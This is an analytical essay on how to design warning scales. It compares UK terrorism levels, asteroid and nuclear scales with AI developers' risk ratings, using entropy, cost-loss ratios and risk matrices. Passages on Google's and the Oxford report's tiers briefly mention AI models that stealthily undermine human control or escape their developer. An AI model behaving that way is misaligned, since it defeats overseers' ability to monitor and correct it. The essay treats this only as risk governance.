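The United Kingdom has published its terrorism threat level since August 1, 2006. Until July 2019 the main level covered international terrorism, and since then it has covered all terrorism. The record for the first 19 years, through July 2025, is as follows.

| Level | Current meaning | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | An attack is highly likely in the near future | 14 | 0.2% |
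| Severe | An attack is highly likely | 3,677 | 53% |
| Substantial | An attack is likely | 3,249 | 47% |
| Moderate | An attack is possible but not likely | 0 | 0% |
| Low | An attack is highly unlikely | 0 | 0% |

UK officials raised the terrorism threat level to critical four times, in response to the airliner plot in August 2006, the car bombs in London and Glasgow in 2007, the Manchester Arena bombing in 2017, and the Parsons Green bombing later that year. They never kept it there for more than four days. By December 2026 the level was back at severe.

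As in the United States, the two lowest levels are unused. But Britain has rated the threat from Northern Irish groups separately, and officials put that threat at moderate in Great Britain from 2012 to 2016, so they are willing to use that level when they think it fits.

### Measuring how varied the use is

Entropy, a measure from information theory, turns a record like this into a single number. Suppose a scale spends a share *p* of its time at some level. Someone who learns that the scale is at that level today gains log₂(1/*p*) bits of information. That is one bit if the scale is there half the time, two bits if it is there a quarter of the time, and almost nothing if it is nearly always there. Entropy is the average gain over all the levels:

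H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

If officials use five levels equally often, each has a share of 0.2 and the entropy is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, the maximum for five levels. If they keep the scale at one level 90 percent of the time and at another 10 percent, the entropy is only 0.47 bits. The common level contributes 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.14 bits and the rare one contributes 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.33 bits.

In the American colours, yellow had a share of 0.971 and contributes 0.04 bits, while orange had a share of 0.029 and contributes 0.15 bits. The total is 0.19 bits, about a twelfth of the maximum for five levels. The British record comes to 1.02 bits, more than five times as much, with the same two levels unused.

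A level that is never used adds nothing to the sum. If the government had deleted green and blue and changed nothing else, the American figure would have stayed at 0.19.

### Why variety is not enough

High entropy does not prove that a scale works. A department that picked one of five colours at random each morning would score the maximum entropy of 2.32 bits, but its readers would learn nothing about terrorism.

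The record for American air passengers has a milder form of the same problem. Domestic flights spent 55 percent of the 3,333 days at orange and the rest at yellow, which gives an entropy of 0.99 bits, almost the maximum for two levels. But nearly all the orange days came in one unbroken stretch at the end, so a passenger in 2010 could have predicted the level before hearing it announced.

Low entropy can also mislead. A good tsunami warning system almost never issues a warning because tsunamis are rare, and officials who issued more warnings to make the record look varied would only raise false alarms.

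A better measure is mutual information, which is how much the level reduces a reader's uncertainty about what will happen. It equals the entropy of the outcome minus the average entropy that remains once the reader knows the level:

I = H(outcome) − H(outcome given level)

In a hypothetical example, a danger strikes on 100 days out of 10,000, and officials issue alerts on 200 days, including 80 of the 100 dangerous ones. Before checking for an alert, a reader has 0.081 bits of uncertainty about whether a given day is dangerous. On alert days, the chance of danger is 40 percent, which leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty. On the other 9,800 days, the chance is 0.2 percent, which leaves 0.021 bits. The weighted average is 0.040 bits, so the alerts remove about half of the reader's original uncertainty.

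| Invented scale | Entropy of the levels | Mutual information with the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Five levels picked at random | 2.32 | 0 |
| Alert on 200 days, 80 of them dangerous | 0.14 | 0.041 |
| Alert on exactly the 100 dangerous days | 0.081 | 0.081 |

The perfect scale has the lowest entropy of the three. Entropy is still useful because it can be computed from the list of past levels alone, and mutual information can never exceed it. The public could therefore learn at most 0.19 bits a day on average from the American national colour level, however skilled the analysts who set it were.

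Mutual information has limitations too. It ignores how bad the outcome is, and a scale on which red reliably meant safety would score as high as one on which red reliably meant danger. It also requires a record of outcomes, which AI developers mostly lack. Since they know what their own rules require, they can instead measure how much a level reduces uncertainty about what someone does in response.

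### Dead levels and reserve levels

The Torino scale for asteroids looks very poor when judged by how often its levels are used. Almost all of the tens of thousands of known near-Earth asteroids are rated 0, and astronomers have never rated one above 4 out of 10.

Only Apophis, an asteroid more than 300 metres wide, has been rated 4. In December 2004 astronomers calculated that its chance of hitting Earth in 2029 was as high as 2.7 percent, but further observations soon ruled out that collision. The highest rating since then was a 3, given in January 2025 to 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres wide. In February astronomers put its chance of hitting Earth in 2032 at 3.1 percent. Within days, they had measured its orbit more accurately and lowered its rating to 0.

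Levels 5 to 10 of the Torino scale have never been used, but they are reserve levels, kept for rare events. The scale defines level 10 as a global catastrophe of a kind that happens once in 100,000 years or less often. Astronomers should have expected at most about 0.00025 such catastrophes in the quarter-century since they adopted the scale.

Designers can test an empty level by naming a case that would meet its written condition, whether from the past, another country or a simulation, and estimating how many such cases should have come up since the scale began. If the cases arise independently and the expected number is *N*, the chance of seeing none is e^−*N*, which is about 5 percent when *N* is 3. If a level should have been used at least three times and never has been, then probably either its definition excludes the cases it was meant for or officials won't use it.

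Level 10 passes, since the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs would have met its condition. The American green level fails at the first step because, without published criteria, nobody can name a case that would qualify. The elevated alert in the newer American system fails at the second step. Its condition is a credible threat, yet it has never been issued, even though the country has had dozens of plots.

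Britain's "low" threat level, which means that an attack is "highly unlikely", is harder to judge. The country has had terrorist violence for most of the past fifty years, so a period that fits this level would be rare, but it is easy to imagine. The level is probably held in reserve for such a period, and keeping it does readers little harm.

### OpenAI's ratings since 2024

OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and the first ratings under it in August 2024. The table gives the ratings from the system cards of 16 releases. "Weapons" covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons until April 2025, when OpenAI narrowed the category to biological and chemical weapons and replaced its autonomy category with self-improvement. A dash means the model fell short of High.

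| Release | Rated | Weapons | Cybersecurity | Autonomy, later self-improvement | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Aug 2024 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| o3-mini | Jan 2025 | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Deep research | Feb 2025 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| o3 and o4-mini | Apr 2025 | – | – | – | Not rated |
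| ChatGPT agent | Jul 2025 | High | – | – | Not rated |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | High | – | – | Not rated |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | High | – | – | Not rated |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Feb 2026 | High | High | – | Not rated |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | High | High | – | Not rated |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | High | High | – | Not rated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jun 2026 | High | High | – | Not rated |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | High | Critical | – | Not rated |
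| GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 2026 | High | Critical | High | Not rated |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Nov 2026 | High | Critical | – | Not rated |

On the old scale, OpenAI gave the first five releases 8 Low ratings and 12 Medium ones, for an entropy of 0.97 bits out of a possible 2 for four levels. On the new scale, it gave the other eleven releases 15 ratings below High, 15 High and 3 Critical, for an entropy of 1.35 bits out of a possible 1.58 for three levels. These entropies are based on few ratings, and a different choice of releases would change them somewhat, but the scale is clearly not stuck the way the American colours were.

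The average hides large differences between the columns. Cybersecurity scores 1.57 bits, close to the maximum, while weapons and self-improvement score 0.44 each. But the cybersecurity ratings simply rise over time, so anyone who knows a model's release date can guess its level. A difference like the one in self-improvement between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol is more useful to a customer choosing between models on sale at the same time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) led with that difference.

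The weapons column looks most like the American record, with ten High ratings in a row since July 2025. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra passed the company's markers on three of the four tests for High, two of which may have become too easy to be useful, and on none of the four for Critical. The High band in weapons is evidently wide, which may explain the run of High ratings, and models may stay in it for a long time. Still, Critical looks like a reserve level, because OpenAI has written down a condition for it and tests each new flagship against that condition.

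A level held in reserve can soon come into use, as happened in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) rated the model High in June, after tests in which it couldn't complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. Ten weeks later, OpenAI released Astra with a rating of Critical.

### What went with Low and Medium

The American task force wanted to remove two levels that nobody had used. In April 2025, OpenAI instead dropped Low and Medium, which accounted for every rating in the table up to that point, and kept High and Critical, which had not yet been used.

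The decision makes more sense in light of what each level required OpenAI to do. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release models rated Low or Medium on the same terms, so the 0.97 bits in those ratings described the models' capabilities but carried no information about what staff had to do. On the new scale, almost every difference in level comes with a difference in required safeguards. OpenAI's safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal gave a similar reason in Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, saying that the framework's purpose was "to focus on catastrophic risks". Testers also no longer had to locate the boundary between Low and Medium, which had no effect on release terms. This mattered more as releases became frequent. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company's tests had to keep up with a faster pace of model improvements.

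OpenAI dropped Persuasion at the same time. It had been rated Medium for all five releases, so the rating had an entropy of zero and didn't help readers compare those models. But it did remind readers that OpenAI considered its models moderately persuasive, and it could have gone up for later models.

In the other categories, readers lost an early warning. Between August 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI's highest rating in weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy rose from Low to Medium. On the new scale, all fifteen of those ratings would have been blank. OpenAI warned in its deep research system card that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, and it gave its first High rating in biology five months later. But someone who followed only the levels after April 2025 would have seen a blank for o3 and then, three months later, a High for ChatGPT agent.

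The same thing happened with self-improvement in 2026. In March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reported that the model had no "plausible chance" of reaching High. In September, OpenAI reported only that GPT-6 Astra did not reach High. GPT-6.2 Astra reached it in November. The first two models are both blank in the table, although GPT-5.4 Thinking was apparently far below the cut-off and GPT-6 Astra was the immediate predecessor of a model that crossed it. An intermediate label might have prompted a regulator to start preparing in September. Google added a lower level to its own scale in April 2026.

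OpenAI was probably right to drop Low, since no new flagship model was likely to receive it again in the weapons category. The case against Medium was weaker. OpenAI could have kept it as a published notice that a model was approaching High, which would have given outsiders a reason to prepare, and attached a modest duty for its own staff, such as more frequent testing.

### Anthropic's four levels

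Anthropic's AI Safety Levels also had an empty level at each end. Its 2023 policy gave a chess program and a 2018 language model as examples of ASL-1. The company's own models were already at ASL-2 when it wrote the scale, and it was never going to release a new flagship model at ASL-1. The level was unused for Anthropic's products from the first day, though it helped readers understand where the scale started.

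The company kept all its models at ASL-2 until May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. For the next nine months it used both levels, generally ASL-3 for larger models and ASL-2 for some smaller ones. The main releases from March 2024 to February 2026 were split roughly evenly between the two levels, so the entropy was about one bit. Because both levels were in use at the same time, customers could learn something from a model's level that they couldn't infer from its release date.

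Anthropic meant ASL-4 to be a reserve level, but in 2023 it had not yet defined the level and had only promised to do so before any model reached ASL-3. Without a definition, nobody could name a case that would qualify, so ASL-4 failed the test that level 10 on the Torino scale passes.

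## Choosing the number of levels and their cut-offs

After deciding what a scale rates, a designer can use the decisions readers face to work out how many levels the scale needs and where each one begins.

### Cut-offs from decisions

Suppose a reader can pay a cost *C* for protection that prevents a loss *L*. If the chance of harm is *p*, the expected loss without protection is *p* × *L*. Protection is therefore worth buying when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or:

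*p* > *C* / *L*

The fraction *C*/*L* is the reader's cost-loss ratio. Someone who can spend $1 to prevent a loss of $10 should act whenever the chance of harm is above 10 percent. This rule assumes that the protection works and that the reader cares only about long-run average costs. Weather forecasters have used it for about a century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* gives real ratios of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads.

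A single cut-off serves only some of these readers. Richardson tested a yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead. Users with a ratio of about 0.3 got up to 40 percent of the benefit of a perfect forecast, while users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no benefit. When forecasters gave probabilities instead, so that each user could choose a cut-off, a much wider range of users benefited.

In an invented example, the danger is that criminals will use a new AI model for a large attack on hospital computers within a year, and three readers follow the rating:

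- The developer can add monitoring for $2 million and would otherwise lose $100 million in legal claims, a ratio of 0.02.
- A hospital can bring in extra security staff for $1 million and would otherwise lose $5 million, a ratio of 0.2.
- A regulator can suspend the model, which would cost its users $600 million and prevent $1 billion in damage, a ratio of 0.6.

| Level | Chance of an attack | Who should act |
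|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 2% | Nobody |
| 2 | 2% to 20% | Developer |
| 3 | 20% to 60% | Developer and hospital |
| 4 | Above 60% | Developer, hospital and regulator |

In general, a scale needs one more level than the number of different ratios among its readers, so three different ratios give four levels. Readers with similar ratios, such as 0.18 and 0.2, can share a cut-off with little loss.

A fifth level starting at 40 percent would change nobody's decision. Merging Levels 2 and 3 would hurt the hospital, which would have to treat a 10 percent chance and a 50 percent chance alike. If it acted on the merged level, it would spend $1 million to avoid an expected loss of $500,000 when the chance was 10 percent. If it didn't act, it would save $1 million but accept an expected loss of $2.5 million when the chance was 50 percent.

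Some cut-offs may work better if they are higher than the cost-loss ratio. When the chance of an attack is just over 20 percent, the hospital's precautions turn out to be unnecessary about four times in five, and its staff may start to ignore the ratings. Roulston and Smith (2004) found that if false alarms make people less likely to comply, warnings can do more good when the cut-off is above the cost-loss ratio. This probably matters more for hospitals and the public than for a developer whose own rules oblige it to act.

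### Likelihood or size

The levels in this example differ in how likely one particular harm is. Many weather services instead base their levels on the size of the event. In *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021) of Australia's weather bureau describe a rain warning with cut-offs at 50 and 100 millimetres. Forecasters issue the highest warning for which the chance of reaching the cut-off is above 25 percent. Taggart and colleagues advise public services against using a different probability for each level.

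Suppose forecasters warned of 50 millimetres of rain only when the chance was above 50 percent, but warned of 100 millimetres when it was above 10 percent. On a day with a 30 percent chance of the smaller amount and a 15 percent chance of the larger, they would have to issue the top warning even though the day didn't qualify for the lower one.

An AI scale should therefore rate either how likely a given harm is or how large a harm has become likely enough to worry about. OpenAI's High and Critical levels are closer to the second kind, but OpenAI doesn't state a probability for them. A service whose readers need different probabilities for different harms can publish separate scales, as Taggart and colleagues suggest.

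### When nobody knows the ratios

Richardson admits that little is known about individual users' costs and losses. The problem is worse with AI, because a regulator can hardly estimate the cost of suspending a model that millions of people use, whereas a hospital can work out what a week of extra security work would cost.

The number of levels depends less on exact ratios than the cut-offs do. If the hospital's ratio were 0.1 or 0.3 instead of 0.2, the scale would still need four levels. The designer only has to know that there are three separate decisions and which reader should act first. A list of the actions readers could take is therefore enough to count the levels.

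The designer can then estimate the cut-offs from past behaviour. If a hospital already pays for extra staff after official warnings that come true one time in ten, it is acting as if its ratio were 0.1 or lower. Taggart and colleagues give a similar method for working out the ratio implied by an existing warning service. The designer can also describe several situations to readers and ask which ones would lead them to act. The answers will be rough, but they are better evidence for where to put a cut-off than a round number is.

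### Even steps and multiplying steps

All the ratios in Richardson's list are 0.125 or lower, so five equal probability bands would put every one of those users' decisions in the lowest band, 0 to 20 percent. Cut-offs at 1, 3 and 10 percent would serve them much better.

Even steps work just as badly for the size of a harm. Suppose a four-level scale covers events that kill between 10 and 100,000 people. With even steps, each level would span about 25,000 deaths, so an attack that killed 50 people would share a level with one that killed 20,000. If each step instead multiplies the death toll by ten, the levels start at 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 deaths.

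The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which dates from 1990, has seven levels, and its designers intended each to be about ten times as severe as the one below. An accident reaches Level 5 if it releases the equivalent of hundreds to thousands of terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) of radioactive iodine into the air. Level 6 covers thousands to tens of thousands, and Level 7 covers more than several tens of thousands.

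The tenfold rule applies only to releases. INES ratings also cover damage inside the plant. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 is at Level 5 because much of the reactor core melted, even though very little iodine escaped. The top level has no upper limit, so Chernobyl and Fukushima are both at Level 7, although Chernobyl's release was roughly ten times as large. Chernobyl released about 5.2 million terabecquerels, and the first official estimates for Fukushima were 370,000 to 630,000.

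The designer should judge the steps between levels by how much the harm increases, not by how much the measured quantity does. Damage rises about fourfold with each hurricane category, even though the categories are fairly even in width, at 15 to 27 miles per hour of wind speed. Equal gains in an AI model's score on a hacking test could also add very different amounts of harm. A rise from 40 to 50 percent might make no difference to attackers, while a rise from 80 to 90 percent might let them run whole operations without a person.

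The steps between levels also have to be larger than the measurement error. If testers can estimate harm only to within a factor of ten, and each cut-off is twice the one below it, the level a model is assigned will depend largely on luck.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations rate likelihood and severity separately and read the level off a grid, called a risk matrix, as the Met Office does for weather warnings. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such grids can misrank risks badly. He found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

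Very different risks can land in the same cell of a risk matrix. A cell might cover harms with a yearly chance of 1 to 10 percent and a cost of $10 million to $1 billion. The smallest risk in it has an expected loss of $100,000 a year, and the largest $100 million, a thousand times as much.

A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. A 1.1 percent chance of losing $11 million has an expected loss of $121,000, while a 0.9 percent chance of losing $900 million has an expected loss of $8.1 million. The matrix may still rate the second risk lower, because it falls in the same loss band but the next likelihood band down. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which this happens to two hazards involving leaking fuel.

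One of Cox's examples uses a grid with four cells. Probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, with a cut-off at 0.5. A risk is low if both values are below the cut-off, high if both are above it and medium otherwise. Suppose the two values add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A hazard with a probability of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 is medium, with an expected harm of 0.065. A hazard with 0.375 for both is low, with an expected harm of 0.141. Every medium risk in this set has a lower expected harm than every low one, so a manager would do better to rank the hazards at random than to use the grid.

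This happens because the likelier hazards are less severe. Eight to Late (2009), a management blog, points out that this pattern is quite common. It probably holds for AI too, since chatbot-assisted fraud is frequent and usually does limited harm, while an engineered epidemic would be rare and enormous.

A designer who has numbers for both likelihood and severity can avoid most of these errors by multiplying the two numbers before assigning a level. Without numbers, publishing the two ratings side by side is safer than combining them.

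### Tiers with numbers

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss how AI risk tiers should work. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) report in *Risk Tiers* that quantitative tiers are best practice where possible. A cut-off would be an X percent chance of Y harm, measured in deaths or dollars. Their example has four tiers, "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", on a grid of likelihood and severity. Cox's criticisms apply to that grid, but they are less serious if each category maps to numbers, as the report requires.

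Caputo and colleagues think cyberattacks suit this method best. Security teams already have systems for reporting incidents, and AI will probably cause small harms in weak systems before it causes large ones in strong systems. The early incidents would give raters data to calculate from.

Other industries have used numerical cut-offs for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the UK's nuclear regulator, which treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The two cut-offs give three levels, each with a different duty for operators.

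Koessler and colleagues would use the numbers to set capability thresholds, and don't yet recommend that AI developers rate each model in this way. A company or regulator decides how much risk is acceptable, traces the steps by which a model could cause harm, and looks for the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Staff then test models for that capability. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests surveying experts to help identify this capability. For example, the experts could say which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points.

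Campos and colleagues also point out that the acceptable risk, the capability threshold and the required safeguards depend on one another, so fixing any two determines the third. In an invented example, society accepts a 1 percent yearly chance of a disaster, and a model without safeguards would bring a 10 percent chance. The safeguards must then stop at least 90 percent of attempts. If the best available safeguards stop only 80 percent, the developer can't release a model so capable that the chance without safeguards would exceed 5 percent.

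The main objection, which Koessler and colleagues largely accept, is that nobody can estimate the risks well enough. There are few past incidents to learn from, the worst harms are rare, and companies know about their models while governments know about the attackers. A company could also choose assumptions that bring its estimate just under the limit. To make this harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts about each step of an attack, so that no one expert controls the overall estimate. Other industries also disagree on what risk is acceptable. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly chance ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

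These are good reasons not to let an estimate alone decide a release, but weaker reasons to avoid estimates when setting cut-offs. A developer that writes a capability threshold has already guessed how much harm the capability would cause, and outsiders can criticise that guess only if the developer publishes it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's framework only 10 percent for combining scenarios with probabilities, because the framework quantifies severe harm but not its likelihood.

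For risks that are hard to calculate, Caputo and colleagues recommend defining tiers by scenarios. The top tier would be a complete scenario, such as a model escaping its developer's control, and lower tiers would be partial versions of it. If scenarios don't work either, Caputo and colleagues would define tiers by capability alone, which is where most developers start. Campos and colleagues propose combining a scenario with a numerical limit, such as a chance of no more than 10 percent a year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

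Whatever method the designer uses, the Oxford report recommends a margin of safety below each cut-off, so that a borderline model goes into the higher tier. The margin should be wider where measurements are worse and where the tier is more dangerous.

### What experts want

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Several statements were about the number of thresholds.

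| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| There should be a single threshold, for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| There should be two tiers of risk thresholds | 0.02 |
| There should be more than two tiers of risk thresholds | 0.50 |
| There should be several tiers of capability thresholds | 0.90 |
| Different capabilities should have different thresholds | 1.06 |

The experts clearly rejected a single cut-off but didn't agree on how many there should be. About a quarter neither agreed nor disagreed with having more than two tiers of risk thresholds, and another 9 percent said they didn't know. They favoured both an upper threshold for unacceptable risk (1.25) and a lower one for broadly acceptable risk (0.91), but were neutral about having exactly those two. They may have wanted more than two, or the wording may have confused them.

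The survey is useful evidence against a division into safe and unsafe. It can't show how many levels a particular scale should have, because the survey statements didn't specify who would read the scale or what they would do at each level. Several participants said the best number depended on the context.

### Room at the top

A scale can also have too few levels at the top. Category 5 hurricanes start at 157 miles per hour, but Hurricane Patricia reached 215 in 2015, exceeding that threshold by more than the combined width of Categories 3 and 4. In 2024 the climate scientists Michael Wehner and James Kossin discussed a hypothetical Category 6 starting at 192 miles per hour. Five storms, all since 2013, would have qualified.

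The US National Hurricane Center was unenthusiastic. Its director, Michael Brennan, said Category 5 already stood for catastrophic wind damage and that the center wanted people to pay more attention to storm surge and rain. Robert Simpson had earlier argued similarly that winds above Category 4 would wreck buildings however well they were engineered. For someone deciding whether to evacuate, they are probably right, since a Category 5 forecast is already reason enough to leave. Wehner and Kossin mainly wanted to show how a warmer climate strengthens storms, which a table of wind speeds can do without a new warning level.

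OpenAI's scale has now filled up in the same way in cybersecurity, one of its three areas. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical there, based on what it could not rule out, and has since given two more models the same rating. The scale still separates these models from older or weaker ones, and its Critical level remains unused in biology and self-improvement. But if OpenAI's next model could break into ten times as many systems as Astra, its cybersecurity rating would be the same. If every new flagship is rated Critical, customers will soon be unable to use the rating to distinguish one from another.

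OpenAI needs a higher level only if it or a government would treat a more capable model differently from Astra. Otherwise, the new level would only give the model a more alarming name. OpenAI might refuse to release a model that could shut down a country's power grid without human help, or a government might insist on guarding the model's weights. In either case, OpenAI should write the cut-off before such a model exists.

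The EU's Code of Practice addresses this problem by requiring measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The final text, from July 2025, also requires developers to outline the safeguards that each tier would need. Developers may use other criteria if tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the four risks that the Code names: weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

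The top cyber tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is nearly identical to Critical, so Astra has presumably reached it. If so, the Code requires OpenAI to add a fourth tier.

This rule is good because it makes a developer plan for a more dangerous model while there is still time. But a developer could comply by writing a tier so extreme that no model would ever reach it. Requiring tiers to be measurable helps a little, since the developer has to name a test, but the test can still be absurdly hard. Under the Code, developers also estimate when they will reach the next tier, and regulators could use that estimate. If a developer expects to take 20 years, it should probably add a tier in between.

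### Room at the bottom

In April 2026, Google's Critical Capability Levels marked only severe harm, so a model could become considerably more dangerous without changing level. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, updated April 2026) explains that the new Tracked Capability Levels should help Google find and assess less extreme risks sooner.

One tracked level covers weapons, and the other covers stealthy models that might undermine human control. Before Google releases a model that has reached either level, its staff must assess the risk that remains after safeguards. At a critical level, they must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. For stealthy models, they repeat the assessment periodically and include risky uses inside the company. If the remaining risk is too high, they add safeguards such as monitoring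 the model's written reasoning.

A year earlier, OpenAI had removed its lower levels, Low and Medium. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI's lower levels did not change the terms of release, while Google's tracked levels require extra work from staff.

Google's design has weaknesses too. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an analysis by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomes the new levels but notes that the two weapons levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which Google doesn't explain. Google could fix this by giving a number for each, such as 100 and 1,000 deaths. The analysis also calls the definition for stealthy models vague and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model meets it.

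Cyberattack has no tracked level, although OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings rose from below High to Critical in about nine months. Google's alert thresholds are not a substitute for one, because they don't mark a smaller harm that warrants its own safeguards.

### Trying the scale on past models

Before adopting a scale, a designer should check which level each past model would fall into. In an invented example, a developer has tested nine models on a simulated company network. The models completed 4, 7, 9, 13, 31, 34, 38, 72 and 85 percent of the tasks, and repeating the test could change any score by about five points.

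| Level | Draft cut-offs | Models | Revised cut-offs | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10% | 4, 7, 9 | Below 20% | 4, 7, 9, 13 |
| 2 | 10% to 32% | 13, 31 | 20% to 54% | 31, 34, 38 |
| 3 | 33% to 35% | 34 | 55% and above | 72, 85 |
| 4 | 36% and above | 38, 72, 85 | Success on a harder test | None yet |

The draft puts the models that scored 31, 34 and 38 on three different levels, although a second round of testing could easily reverse their order. It also puts the models that scored 38 and 85 on the same level. The revised cut-offs fall in the gaps between groups of scores, and the new top level leaves room for a stronger model.

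The designer then has to check the revised cut-offs against the decisions they are meant to guide. Lowering a cut-off gives some models protection slightly early. In this example every cut-off moves up, so some models lose protection instead. The model that scored 13 loses any protection that Level 2 requires, and the one that scored 38 drops from Level 4 to Level 2. The designer should raise a cut-off only if nobody needed to act at the old one. If somebody did, the developer needs a more precise test around that score.

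Nine models is a small sample, and the next model's score may fall into a gap between the earlier scores. The developer should therefore set the cut-offs before testing that model, because a company that already knows its new model scored 57 has a reason to prefer a cut-off of 60.

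## Saying how certain a rating is

Even when a cut-off is well placed, testers are often unsure which side of it a model is on. A warning level can reflect how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how sure the rater is. Most scales, including those for AI, combine all three into one word or colour.

### One colour, several meanings

The Met Office's grid for weather warnings has four steps each for likelihood and impact, from very low to high. Red requires the highest grade on both, while yellow covers many more combinations. One yellow warning might mean a 70 percent chance of snow that would cost a region £1 million in delays, an expected loss of £700,000. Another might mean a 5 percent chance of a storm that would cost £200 million, an expected loss of £10 million. Commuters should probably leave early for the snow, while a hospital should test its generators for the storm.

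The Met Office addresses this by printing the grid in each warning, with a tick in the relevant cell. Readers can then tell the snow from the storm if they read the whole warning, but not if they see only a yellow triangle on a phone.

The UK terrorism threat levels leave out how severe an attack would be. At "severe", an attack is "highly likely", but it could be a stabbing or a bomb on an airliner. Only the definition of "critical" mentions time, and it says just "the near future". British intelligence analysts have a standard yardstick on which "highly likely" stands for 80 to 90 percent, but the public definitions give no numbers. Suppose "severe" meant an 85 percent chance of at least one attack, and attacks came independently. The public definition would then fit both an average of about two attacks a year, if the chance were measured over a year, and about 23 a year, if it were measured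 over a month.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer, by contrast, rates only certainty. It puts a substance in Group 1 if there is sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in people, however small the effect. In 2015 the agency added processed meat to the group, which already included tobacco smoke, and some newspapers reported that bacon was as dangerous as cigarettes. The agency had meant only that the evidence was strong in both cases.

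A rater can combine certainty and likelihood into one number for a decision that must be made today, but that number doesn't show whether more testing could change it. Suppose testers know that model A is over a threshold and give it a 10 percent chance of enabling a major attack this year. They think model B has a 50 percent chance of being over the threshold, with a 20 percent chance of an attack if it is and none if it isn't. That also comes to 10 percent, so an insurer would charge the same for both. But a better test could move B's figure to 20 percent or zero, while A's would stay the same. That gives the developer a good reason to delay B, but not A, for two weeks of testing.

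### What people understand by "likely"

Sherman Kent, a historian who ran the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s and 1960s, found out by accident how differently people read words for probability. In March 1951 the office wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent put the chance of an attack at about 65 percent. The official had assumed it was much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

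In a 1964 essay, Kent proposed fixed numerical meanings for words such as "probable", which would mean 75 percent, give or take 12 points. Many analysts, whom Kent called "poets", disliked the idea.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" as a chance above 90 percent and "unlikely" as a chance below 33 percent. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. The answers were much closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, even among volunteers who had its table of definitions.

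In 2014 Budescu and colleagues published a larger version of the study, with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. One group could consult the table, and the other saw the numerical range beside the word in each sentence. Printing the range in the sentence raised the share of answers within the official range from roughly a quarter to roughly 40 percent.

Bonnie Wintle and colleagues found a bigger gain in 2019 with the probability terms that American intelligence agencies use. Among 924 participants, answers matched the official meaning 32 percent of the time when people had no guide and 66 percent of the time when the numerical range appeared in brackets after the term. Showing the definitions only when people clicked or hovered over something made little difference.

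AI developers generally define their levels in a framework and publish the ratings in another document, so their readers, like the people who had to click, must look up what a rating means. Developers should print the meaning next to the rating, although a third of readers may still get it wrong.

### Astra's two ratings

OpenAI moved GPT-6 Astra to Critical in two steps. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of internal tests that it called preliminary, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. On September 1, two days before the release, it said it now believed that Astra met the threshold.

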